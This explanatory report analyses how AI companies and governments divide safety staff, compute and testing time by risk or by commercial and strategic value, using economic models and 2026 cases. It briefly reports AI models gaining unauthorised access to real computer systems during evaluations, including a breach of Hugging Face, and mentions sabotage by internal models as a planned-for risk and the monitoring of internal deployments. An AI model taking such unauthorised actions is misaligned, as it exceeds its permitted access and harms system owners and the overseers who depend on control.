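# How AI developers and governments allocate safety resources by strategic value

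## What safety resources are and what makes a deployment strategically valuable

AI safety resources are the staff, computing power, money and time that companies and governments divide among the AI systems they have to make safe. Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind build large models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software or carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its time. Users may use such a model to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The model may also make errors in work that people rely on, or take damaging actions that nobody asked for.

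No developer can give every system all the attention it might use, so developers have to set priorities. Companies and governments say that effort should go where the expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) is greatest. But the same systems earn money, keep a company ahead of its rivals and add to a state's power. This value could lead a company to guard its most prized system more closely than the danger warrants, or to leave out safeguards that would slow the system down.

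### The resources

Safety resources are the staff, computing power, money and time that a developer or government uses to reduce harm from an AI system, including time for testing and any delay it accepts. Much of this goes into safeguards, which limit harm from a model in use. Safeguards include classifiers that screen requests and answers for misuse, monitoring, limits on access, and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Some resources go into tests and into alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend.

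Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in early April. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. Most had done so by early summer. Fortune (2026) reported the same number and starting month, relying on Anthropic's account. The figure slightly overstates the number of staff moved to safety, since reliability is also a commercial goal. Still, the effort shows that a company can move a large group of engineers from products to protection within a few months, and that it builds fewer products as a result.

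Computing power is even easier to move, because the chips that monitor one model could instead serve customers or train the next model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare estimate of how much computing monitoring uses. For every 100 units of inference compute (the computing used to run a model and produce output) that OpenAI monitors, the monitoring takes roughly another 20, though the share varies a good deal between workloads.

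Testing time is scarcer because testers need a model that is nearly finished, and the gap between that point and release is short. Testing teams can move from one model to another, but they can't extend a release schedule. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they get far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Good tests of a model's hacking skills are also becoming too expensive to build, because larger tests use more and more computing power. Outside testers include the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two countries' public testing bodies for advanced AI.

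Only the developer can make time for safety work by accepting delays to its models. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI saw signs that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have critical hacking abilities. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI wrote that making its research environments more secure had also taken a lot of money and time from frontier research.

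Delay differs from the other resources because its cost depends on the model. An engineer costs about the same whichever model she works on, but a two-week delay costs far more for a flagship than for a minor product. If developers or governments do relax safeguards for strategically valuable models, delay is one of the safeguards they are more likely to relax. Money is the most flexible resource because it can hire people and rent chips, but it cannot add time before a fixed launch date.

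### Who uses the model

A deployment makes a model available to a given group of users, whether the public, one customer, a government or the developer's own staff. One model can have several deployments at once, each with its own safeguards.

Anyone can sign up for a public product, so the developer knows little about the users and relies on automatic controls. For example, Anthropic runs classifiers on the inputs and outputs of its generally available models to block things like requests for malware. In a restricted release, a model or its most dangerous capabilities go only to selected users. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives to certain partners, runs without cyber safeguards. Companies that test models for hacking skills also get versions with weaker safeguards, because they can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to try.

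Government customers, from tax offices to armies, have their own rules. In the United States, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, set the rules for federal agencies in an April 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI and write an impact assessment before using it, among other minimum safeguards.

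Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, especially for research on the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give internal systems powers that no customer gets, such as starting a training run. Internal use is already extensive. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude writes most of the new code that enters its production software. Outsiders see little of this because internal use produces no customer complaints or press reviews.

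### What a deployment is worth

A deployment's strategic value is its worth to its developer or a state in revenue, competitive lead or national power, as distinct from the harm it could do. Revenue comes mainly from paying users. A competitive lead can come from internal use. Kwon and Casper argue that a company that automates scarce expertise, including its own AI research, gains an advantage too valuable to give up. National power covers military and intelligence uses as well as a country's general standing in the technology. Vought opened his memorandum with the aim of "global AI dominance" for the United States. These categories overlap, since a defence contract also brings in revenue and a best-selling chatbot funds research.

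The companies' safety rules also take competitive lead into account. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI had kept the option of adjusting its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk did not rise.

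### The official goal

Those rules are part of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Most of these frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to help people with a basic science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon.

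The stated principle behind such rules is to allocate safety resources by risk. Anthropic (2026) writes, on the page with its policy's history, that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Vought told federal agencies that their risk management should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". Neither text mentions revenue or national power as a reason to protect one system more than another. Anthropic does concede in its policy that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it makes a named officer responsible for ensuring that the policy gets sufficient resources.

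For the purpose of judging a choice, allocation by risk means giving each deployment safety resources according to how much expected harm they would prevent there. This can differ from the size of the risk, because extra effort hardly reduces some large risks and greatly reduces some modest ones. The allocation also depends on somebody's estimate of the harm, so a developer can follow the principle sincerely and still assign its people to the wrong work. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had left some other runs with tool access uncovered. It has since widened the monitoring.

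### Three patterns and how to tell them apart

A company can sell a model as a consumer chatbot, supply it to a defence ministry and use it to write the company's own code. In this example, the chatbot earns the most revenue, the ministry's version adds to national power, and the coding version helps the company finish its next model before its rivals do. The three uses also carry different risks. A few of the chatbot's millions of anonymous users will want help with a crime. The ministry's version has few users, and their identities are known, but an error there may kill people. Inside the company, the model works close to the systems that train its successors, and Anthropic lists sabotage by a model in that position among the risks it plans for.

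Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten more safety engineers would prevent 2 units of expected harm on the chatbot, 5 at the ministry and 8 in the company's own use. Under allocation by risk, the engineers go to the company's own use. If the company assigns them to the chatbot because it earns the most, that is extra protection, where a valuable deployment gets more safety resources than its risk alone would justify. If the company leaves a safeguard off the ministry's version because it would slow the ministry's work, that is an exemption, where a valuable deployment gets fewer safeguards because they would slow or limit it. Both can occur in the same deployment, for example when a company guards a model's weights carefully but cuts short the tests of its behaviour.

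Nobody publishes figures like these, so an outsider has to work from staff moves, test reports, waivers, contract terms and release dates. Each pattern should look different in that evidence.

| Pattern | What one would expect to find in the records |
| --- | --- |
| Allocation by risk | Staff and safeguards shift after new test results or incidents, and a deployment that earns little gets the same care as an equally dangerous one that earns a lot |
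| Extra protection | Of two deployments with similar abilities, users and access, the more valuable one gets longer tests, more staff or tighter security |
| Exemption | A safeguard that comparable deployments have is missing, the reason is speed, cost or rivalry, and no other measure does its job |

The last condition in the table applies to arrangements like one Anthropic planned in 2024. Anthropic would let some partners use its models with adjusted safeguards after checking how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their purpose was. It described this vetting as a compensating control. If vetting lowers the chance of misuse as much as the missing classifier would have, the arrangement is allocation by risk. One test is whether an equally trustworthy partner with little money, such as a university laboratory, gets the same terms.

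Stated reasons also help, where they exist. Under Vought's memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for high-impact AI if applying it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, which is a reason based on risk. The officer may also waive a safeguard if it would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A waiver on that second ground fits the definition of an exemption, though it may still be sensible, since stopping a critical service can also hurt people. Agencies must generally publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, so outsiders can at least see which ground the agency chose. The memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, which other policies govern, so their absence from it is weak evidence about how well they are protected.

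Company records are harder to interpret. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk rating, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required (Fortune, July 2026). OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not shown. Both sides agreed that the safeguards were missing but disagreed about whether the framework required them. If the experts were right, OpenAI breached its framework, but calling the breach an exemption in the sense used here would also require evidence that OpenAI skipped the safeguards because they would have slowed or limited a valuable product.

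### Why value and risk coincide

A harder problem is that value and risk tend to rise together, because capability increases both. Defenders will pay for a model that finds software flaws, but it is just as useful to attackers. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that the biological and chemical capabilities it tracks enable discoveries as well. Popularity also increases both value and risk, since a product with a hundred million users earns more than one with a thousand and gives more people the chance to misuse it. Inside a company, each permission an AI agent receives makes it more useful and increases the damage it can do. Security for model weights is perhaps the clearest case, because it protects both the developer's trade secrets and the public.

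Devoting many safety resources to a flagship model therefore does not by itself show bias. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra and to cyber-related work in general. Astra was a frontier model with obvious commercial promise, but OpenAI also thought it might have critical hacking abilities. The allocation alone does not show whether OpenAI was protecting a valuable product or limiting a danger.

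Deployments that are dangerous but earn little, or lucrative but pose little danger, give better evidence of whether developers allocate safety resources by risk or by strategic value than deployments that are both dangerous and lucrative. Changes over time can also help, such as when a rival launches a new model. A quick release then becomes more valuable to a company, but the dangers of its own unreleased model don't change. If the company cuts its tests short at that point, risk is a poor explanation for the decision.

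Anthropic has described a possible case of a dangerous activity that brings in no direct revenue. It says the security effort that began in April overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, in which models worked with their cyber safeguards deliberately turned off. In July, the company reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. Because evaluations earn nothing directly, this gap would be expected if Anthropic allocated protection by value, but also if it had misjudged where the danger lay. The company's own explanation, that operational security failed and the models' alignment was flawed, is closer to the second possibility.

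## Why a developer's best allocation can differ from society's

A company bears only part of the harm its models do, so even if it knows exactly how dangerous each of its deployments is, it can still divide its safety resources in a way that leaves more harm than necessary. The company loses directly if a thief copies its model weights, but if someone uses its chatbot to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner bears the loss and the company may never hear of it. A small mathematical model can show how far this makes the company's best allocation differ from society's.

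### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that a developer has several deployments. Without any safety resources, deployment i does an expected harm of H_i. If the developer spends s_i units of safety resources on it, the harm that remains is

H_i · exp(−k · s_i)

where exp is the exponential function and k measures how effective a unit of safety is. With k = 0.3, each unit removes about 26% of the harm that is still there, so the first unit prevents more than the second, and the second more than the third.

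The best allocation for society minimizes total harm. If one more unit would prevent more harm at deployment 2 than at deployment 1, moving a unit from 1 to 2 lowers the total. Such moves stop helping only when the last unit prevents as much harm at one deployment as at the other, so k · H_i · exp(−k · s_i) must be the same for every deployment that receives any units. In the model, allocation by risk means following this rule of equal marginal returns.

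Governments do not always follow this rule, which is older than AI policy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress created a fund to help states protect themselves. More than a third of the money was split equally among the states and the rest was divided by population, regardless of how many likely targets each state had. In *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States*, Cromwell and Drozd (2008) instead proposed allocating the money so that the marginal expected loss is equal across all targets.

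The developer applies the same rule but replaces H_i with L_i, the part of H_i that it would bear itself through lost customers, lawsuits, fines and damage to its reputation. Its best allocation makes k · L_i · exp(−k · s_i) equal across deployments.

For example, suppose a developer has a budget of 10 units to divide between two equally dangerous deployments, with H = 100 for each and k = 0.3. The developer would bear a loss of 50 from the first, its flagship, and 5 from the second. Its rule implies that s_1 − s_2 = (1/k) · ln(L_1/L_2), where ln is the natural logarithm. The difference is about 7.68, and the two amounts must add up to 10, so the flagship gets 8.84 units and the other deployment gets 1.16.

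| | Safety on 1 | Safety on 2 | Harm left on 1 | Harm left on 2 | Total harm left | Developer's own loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society's best allocation | 5 | 5 | 22.31 | 22.31 | 44.63 | 12.27 |
| Developer's best allocation | 8.84 | 1.16 | 7.06 | 70.56 | 77.62 | 7.06 |

The developer cuts its own loss by about two fifths but raises total harm by about three quarters. With this allocation, one more unit of safety resources would prevent 18.3 units of harm on the second deployment, ten times as much as on the flagship, yet the developer has no reason to move a unit there.

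In this example, the division of the budget depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so a fine that doubled both, to 100 and 10, would not change it. A developer that bore 1% of the harm from each deployment would divide a fixed budget exactly as society would. If the ratio rises above about 20, the second deployment gets nothing.

### When the developer also chooses how much to spend

In practice a developer also decides how large the budget is, and safety costs it something. (What companies actually spend is a separate matter.) Let c_i be the cost of one unit of safety on deployment i, including delay, refusals that annoy honest users, and slower research. The developer now minimises L_i · exp(−k · s_i) + c_i · s_i. It adds safety until the last unit saves as much as it costs, which gives

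s_i = (1/k) · ln(k · L_i / c_i)

as long as k · L_i is greater than c_i. Otherwise it spends nothing.

With the same two deployments and a cost of 1 per unit, the developer spends 9.03 units on the flagship and 1.35 on the other. Society would spend 11.34 on each if it faced the same costs. The flagship therefore gets almost seven times as much as an equally dangerous deployment, but still less than society would spend on it. Comparing deployments within one company can show that one gets extra protection, but not that any of them is safe enough.

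Strategic value, V, enters the formula twice. A failure in a valuable deployment costs the developer more, and so does anything that slows the deployment down. Suppose that L grows in proportion to V^α and c in proportion to V^β. An exponent of 1 means that the quantity doubles when V doubles, and an exponent of 0 means that V makes no difference. Putting both into the formula gives

s = constant + ((α − β)/k) · ln V

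Safety therefore rises with strategic value only when the exponent α exceeds the exponent β. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, a deployment worth ten times as much gets 3.84 more units of safety, and with the values swapped it gets 3.84 fewer. Whether more valuable deployments get extra protection or an exemption can't be settled by theory alone.

The exponents probably differ between resources, though. For staff, whose cost hardly depends on the model, β is near 0, and any positive α gives the flagship more of them. For delay, whose cost grows roughly in line with revenue, β should be near 1, so the flagship gets longer tests only if the developer's loss grows faster than in proportion to value. That seems doubtful for a company whose customers would find it hard to switch. A developer could well be consistent with its own interests in guarding its flagship's weights closely while hurrying its tests.

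More safety need not mean less harm, either. At the developer's optimum, the harm that remains is

H_i · c_i / (k · L_i)

If H, L and c all grow in proportion to V, the developer spends the same on a large deployment as on a small one, and the remaining harm grows in proportion to V.

### What security economics adds

The model above is close to one from the economics of computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb considered a firm that protects one set of information, such as a list of customers. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability v, which they call the vulnerability. Spending z dollars lowers that probability to S(z, v). If L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks, the firm maximises

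[v − S(z, v)] · L − z

A developer should spend on security until the last dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss, so information with a higher L gets more protection. This result isn't evidence for extra protection, because the model can't produce the opposite. In the model, one unit of security always costs one dollar, however valuable the information, which amounts to setting β to 0.

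Gordon and Loeb also show that a firm shouldn't always spend the most where it is most vulnerable, because very exposed information can be too expensive to protect. In one of their models, the probability of a breach is S = v^(a·z+1), where v is the vulnerability, z is the spending and a measures how productive the spending is. With a loss of $400,000 and a = 0.00001, the firm should spend only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Their example of very exposed information is a company's plan to sell a division, which so many people could leak that monitoring them all isn't worthwhile. An AI equivalent might be a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can then strip out its safeguards. Low spending on a dangerous deployment is therefore weak evidence that the developer neglects it for commercial reasons, since the developer may have found that spending there does little.

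Gordon and Loeb also found that, for two families of functions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson notes that the exponential form used above has the same ceiling. But he constructs another function that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and for which a firm should spend up to 50%. When one condition is slightly relaxed, the figure approaches 100%. The 37% figure therefore can't show whether a company spends enough on safety unless someone first measures how quickly its spending reduces harm.

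Several of the model's other limits matter for AI. Gordon and Loeb assume that new security spending has no fixed costs, but a developer may have to build an expensive test before it learns anything. They also leave out investments that protect several sets of information with correlated risks, and they explicitly exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets.

### Attackers who choose their target

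So far the danger of each deployment has depended only on the developer's spending there, but criminals and hostile states can look for the weakest deployment. In *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell criticised the US Department of Homeland Security for not fully accounting for terrorists changing their targets in response to new defences. The department wanted to allocate money by risk, but Powell argued that this omission could lead to significant misallocation.

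His later *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009) studied a defender that must divide its resources before an attacker picks a site. In equilibrium, the defender makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible. This can give a different allocation from equalising marginal returns. In an invented example, two deployments each have H = 100 and share a budget of 10, but safety work is less effective on the second, with k = 0.3 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Minimising the sum of the two harms gives the first deployment 5.25 units and the second 4.75, leaving harms of 20.7 and 62.2. An attacker who can strike once and wants to do the most damage will strike the second and do 62.2. If the defender instead spends 2.5 and 7.5, both remaining harms are 47.2, so the attacker can do no more than that.

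The second allocation is worse against accidents, which aren't directed at weak points, because its harms add up to more (94.5 instead of 82.9). A developer faces accidents and attackers at once. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) covers this kind of problem, using a health service that has to prepare for both bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. It also covers a defender who is unsure which targets the attacker prefers. AI developers are often in that position, since they can't easily tell which product a malicious user will try.

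If misuse moves easily between products, extra protection for a flagship pushes some attackers towards the company's other deployments. How many move depends on how similar the products are. A fraudster can switch from one chatbot to another in minutes, but someone who wants to steal a particular company's weights has no other target that would do.

### Work that protects every deployment

Some safety work applies to only one deployment, such as checking a particular customer's identity or tuning a classifier for one product. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, by contrast, can protect every product built on it, and alignment research may also carry over to the next model. Powell's 2007 paper examines border defence and intelligence, which similarly protect all sites at once if they succeed.

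Shared safety work changes the calculation because its benefits add up across deployments. In the earlier example, the two deployments are equally dangerous, the budget is 10, and the developer's losses are 50 and 5. If the developer can also fund shared work, that work is less effective per unit (k = 0.2 instead of 0.3) but protects both deployments. Society would put the whole budget into it, and total harm would fall from 44.6 to 27.1. The developer would put only 4.64 units into shared work and spend the other 5.36 on its flagship.

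The developer underinvests in shared work because it counts the benefit to the second deployment at a twentieth of its real size. Even so, total harm falls to 47.5, from 77.6 when the developer could invest only in separate protection. The second deployment gains the most. It no longer gets resources of its own, but its remaining harm drops from 70.6 to 39.6 because it benefits from shared work that the developer did mainly for its flagship.

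A minor product with no safety team of its own may still get most of its protection from safeguards shared with other products, so neglect shouldn't be judged by dedicated staff alone. But shared safeguards only help where the risks are similar. Refusal training in English may do little for users who write in another language, and a model used inside the company may run without the refusals. Shared safeguards can also fail everywhere at once, and the model above gives no extra weight to that possibility because it only adds up expected harms.

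Published safety research gives other companies the same benefit. A developer that considers only its own losses would ignore the harm its research prevents at a rival, and might even count the rival's gain as a loss.

### Races between developers

Competition mainly affects the cost of safety, c, because a delay hurts a developer more when a rival can use it to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

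A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of

m / (e · n)

or full safety if that number is 1 or more. With m = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the probability rises to 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety.

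In the model, a disaster leaves even the team that causes it with nothing, but teams still cut their precautions because they fear losing to a rival. If the race is as intense as the model assumes, making developers pay for the harm they cause would therefore not be enough by itself to prevent this.

More information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, m = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. When both teams know both capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead means little safety. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead follows a similar logic.

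The paper makes the restrictive assumptions that there is one prize, only the winner's safety matters, and each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Companies today sell competing models side by side, and some safety work helps sales because business customers want reliable products. Even under the paper's assumptions, danger falls as capability matters more relative to risk-taking (a higher m), because skimping on safety then gains little. The paper does not address how one company divides its resources among several deployments, but it helps explain why β might be high for whichever model a company thinks will decide the race.

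### Using a model less widely

A company can also reduce harm by giving its AI less to do. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on cybersecurity. Better AI makes the firm more productive. But if the firm's access controls are weak, it also has to give a more capable system wider access to data and more power to act, so a break-in does more damage.

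Let θ be the AI's capability and λ the severity of a breach. When λ · θ is greater than 1, the firm's best security spending per unit of AI use is

√(λ · θ) − 1

This rises with capability. The firm may also limit its use of AI. If λ is above 1, the firm uses AI less widely as capability (θ) rises, until θ reaches λ, after which use grows again. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. In a numerical illustration, he set λ from IBM's figures on the average cost of data breaches, with the global average of $4.88 million as 1. This gave 0.71 for retail and 2 for healthcare. At a capability of 2, firms in both sectors would choose a use level of 4 if there were no cyber risk. With the risk, retail firms choose 2.62 and healthcare firms choose 1.00.

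Some of the damage falls on outsiders, such as customers and partner firms. When Choi includes this damage and assumes a regulator can limit AI use but not set security spending, the best level of use falls from 1.84 to 0.26 for financial firms and to zero for hospitals. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates, but they show that a firm that already looks cautious may still be using AI more widely than is good for everyone else.

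Choi's paper describes companies that use AI rather than those that develop it, though a developer that runs its own model internally faces a similar choice. The paradox disappears if the firm can limit what a capable system can access. It may also weaken under competition, which Choi does not model. Choi notes that a firm might adopt a frontier system because its rivals do, even if the system would lower the firm's value if it were alone in the market.

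### Whose idea of safety counts

The models so far treat safety as a single quantity that everyone measures the same way. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines when this is reasonable. It separates two ways to make a developer safer. Better safety techniques give more safety for the same sacrifice of usefulness, while a larger safety budget means the developer accepts a bigger sacrifice. In the notation used here, better techniques raise k or lower c, and a larger budget comes from a higher L.

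Redwood describes one kind of developer that shares the observer's values but has a competitor close behind, and another that cares much less about the risks but has safety-minded staff who can press it for concessions. Both may still choose measures efficiently. For example, staff who can threaten to resign can ask for the measures that give the most safety at a given cost to the company.

This does not hold if the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is safe. A company that wants to calm its employees will choose the measures that please them most for the resources used. Outside assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, and legislators on rules where someone can check compliance. Redwood thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the efficient ones. If it is right, L_i measures how much blame the company expects, and a visible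 problem in a famous product can get more work than a worse problem in an obscure deployment.

Redwood also argues that a developer with more capability to spare may devote more resources to safety, because further progress is worth less to it. That would make a dominant company safer than a struggling one, other things being equal. Redwood expects the effect to be weaker in practice, since advances leak to competitors.

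According to another argument, commercial incentives determine the equilibrium level of safety. Without outside help, the developer would spend 9.03 units on the flagship. If a charity supplies 3 units of the same work, the developer's best response is to supply only 6.03, so the total doesn't change. On the neglected deployment, where the developer would spend 1.35 units, the same contribution raises the total to 3 and cuts the remaining harm from 66.7 to 40.7. Outside money would therefore do the most good on work that companies have little reason to pay for.

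Companies and governments learn about danger partly from visible failures, and an incident can raise the loss a company expects. Work that prevents small failures may therefore prevent the alarm that would have led to more safety spending later. On this view, it makes more sense to fund policy advocacy or ambitious alignment research, neither of which reduces the number of early warnings.

The offset is complete only if the company treats the outside work as a perfect substitute for its own and quickly cuts back in response. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. New techniques also affect the outcome differently from donated labour. If research doubles k on the flagship from 0.3 to 0.6, the developer's spending falls from 9.03 to 5.67 units, but the remaining harm still halves, from 6.7 to 3.3. The case against preventing small failures is even weaker, because the failures are certain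 to hurt people and the later reforms may never come.

### Harms that cannot be undone

All of these models fit catastrophes less well, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, so L_i stops growing at some point while H_i does not. Suppose the second deployment in the original example could cause harm of 10,000 instead of 100, but the developer's own loss from it is still 5. With the budget fixed at 10, the developer still spends 1.16 units there and leaves a total harm of about 7,063. The best allocation for society would put the whole budget there and leave a total harm of about 598. A state that values the deployment for national power might bear more of the harm than the company does, but it would also count delay as a greater loss.

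Expected harm itself may be the wrong measure. By that measure, a 1% chance of losing 10,000 equals a certain loss of 100. This is reasonable for losses that a society can absorb repeatedly, but much less reasonable for a loss it can't recover from. For this reason, Gordon and Loeb drop the assumption of risk neutrality for very large losses, and note that a risk-averse investor would spend more on protection.

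Waiting is also more valuable when a harm would be permanent, because the developer can learn more about its AI model before doing something irreversible. The formula for s_i treats delay only as a drawback, since a single-period model leaves out this benefit. A developer can respond to an ordinary failure by revising its estimate of L_i and spending more next time, but after an irreversible failure, revising the estimate is too late to protect the people harmed.

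## How much staff and compute AI companies spend on safety

The formulas above assume a developer's safety budget is known. Outsiders have to estimate it, because AI companies publish little about their safety spending and the few percentages they release measure different things.

### Counting safety staff

In early 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to tell a Bloomberg Opinion columnist how many people they employed on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) instead reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at the four companies, or about 3% of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000.

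According to the column, Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. Its count of 373 is generous because it includes people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000. But the search probably also missed people whose public profiles don't mention safety, and Olson calls the result a rough approximation.

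OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, though they again declined to give their own figures. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people there have the main job of reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of all its key teams. This is plausible, since an engineer who protects model weights may have the same job title as any other security engineer. In April, the month after the column appeared, Anthropic also began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, which is more people than the safety staff Glass.ai had found there.

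The objection is hard to assess because the companies don't publish the relevant numbers. If Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be just under 7%. The share would reach 10% only if Glass.ai had missed about two thirds of them.

Even an exact headcount wouldn't show whether safety staff are working where they are most needed. Glass.ai's total doesn't separate people who work on a consumer chatbot from people who monitor models inside the company. Small teams can also achieve a lot. Olson mentions that about a dozen people, in a workforce of some 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding, and that one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Claude should behave. She uses both examples to argue that companies get a lot of publicity from projects with few staff, but the examples also show that headcount is a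 poor measure of results, especially for work that affects every product a company sells.

Such counts also go out of date when companies reorganise. OpenAI reportedly broke up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in the summer of 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which relies on the Financial Times, adds that senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If they do the same work under different titles, a search of public profiles would find fewer safety staff even though the amount of safety work hadn't changed. OpenAI would be doing less, however, if they have to fit that work around other duties.

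Outsiders can also estimate the share from companies' research publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles and dates of research outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then estimated how the safety share changed over time at each company. It warns that the difference between DeepMind and the other two is partly an artefact, because listing a paper in an index is not the same as putting a post on a company's front page. A bigger weakness in using this method to estimate spending is that companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and to advertise safety research, so safety's share of publications is probably higher than its share of the work.

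### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Compute, or computing power, is easier to measure than staff effort. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It announced a Superalignment team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike.

The promise was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in mid-2023, a fixed amount, though people often shorten it to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, as Olson does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, reports that OpenAI's data centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, 20% of the initial capacity would be just under 7% of the total a year later and about 2% after two years. But "secured" may have included chips that OpenAI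 had ordered but not yet received, in which case the promise amounted to more than a fifth of the machines then running. The wording also left open whether the team would get the compute evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

The team seems to have received far less compute than any of these readings implies. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allowance never came close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

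OpenAI probably fell well short, since several people gave the same account and Leike put his name to part of it, though they had lost an argument over resources and so aren't neutral witnesses. The reason is less clear. The team's work on dangers from future models brought in no revenue and might have helped rivals as much as OpenAI, so a company that considers only its own losses would underfund it. But OpenAI's leaders may also have come to doubt the research itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told The New Yorker that so many safety researchers had left because his "vibes don't really fit with a lot of this traditional A.I.-safety stuff". This suggests that he and the researchers disagreed about which safety work is worth doing, as well as about how much computing power it should get.

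### Shares of compute in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it allocates compute. In a sample week from July 13 to 20, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Within research driven by AI, safety's share was about 12%.

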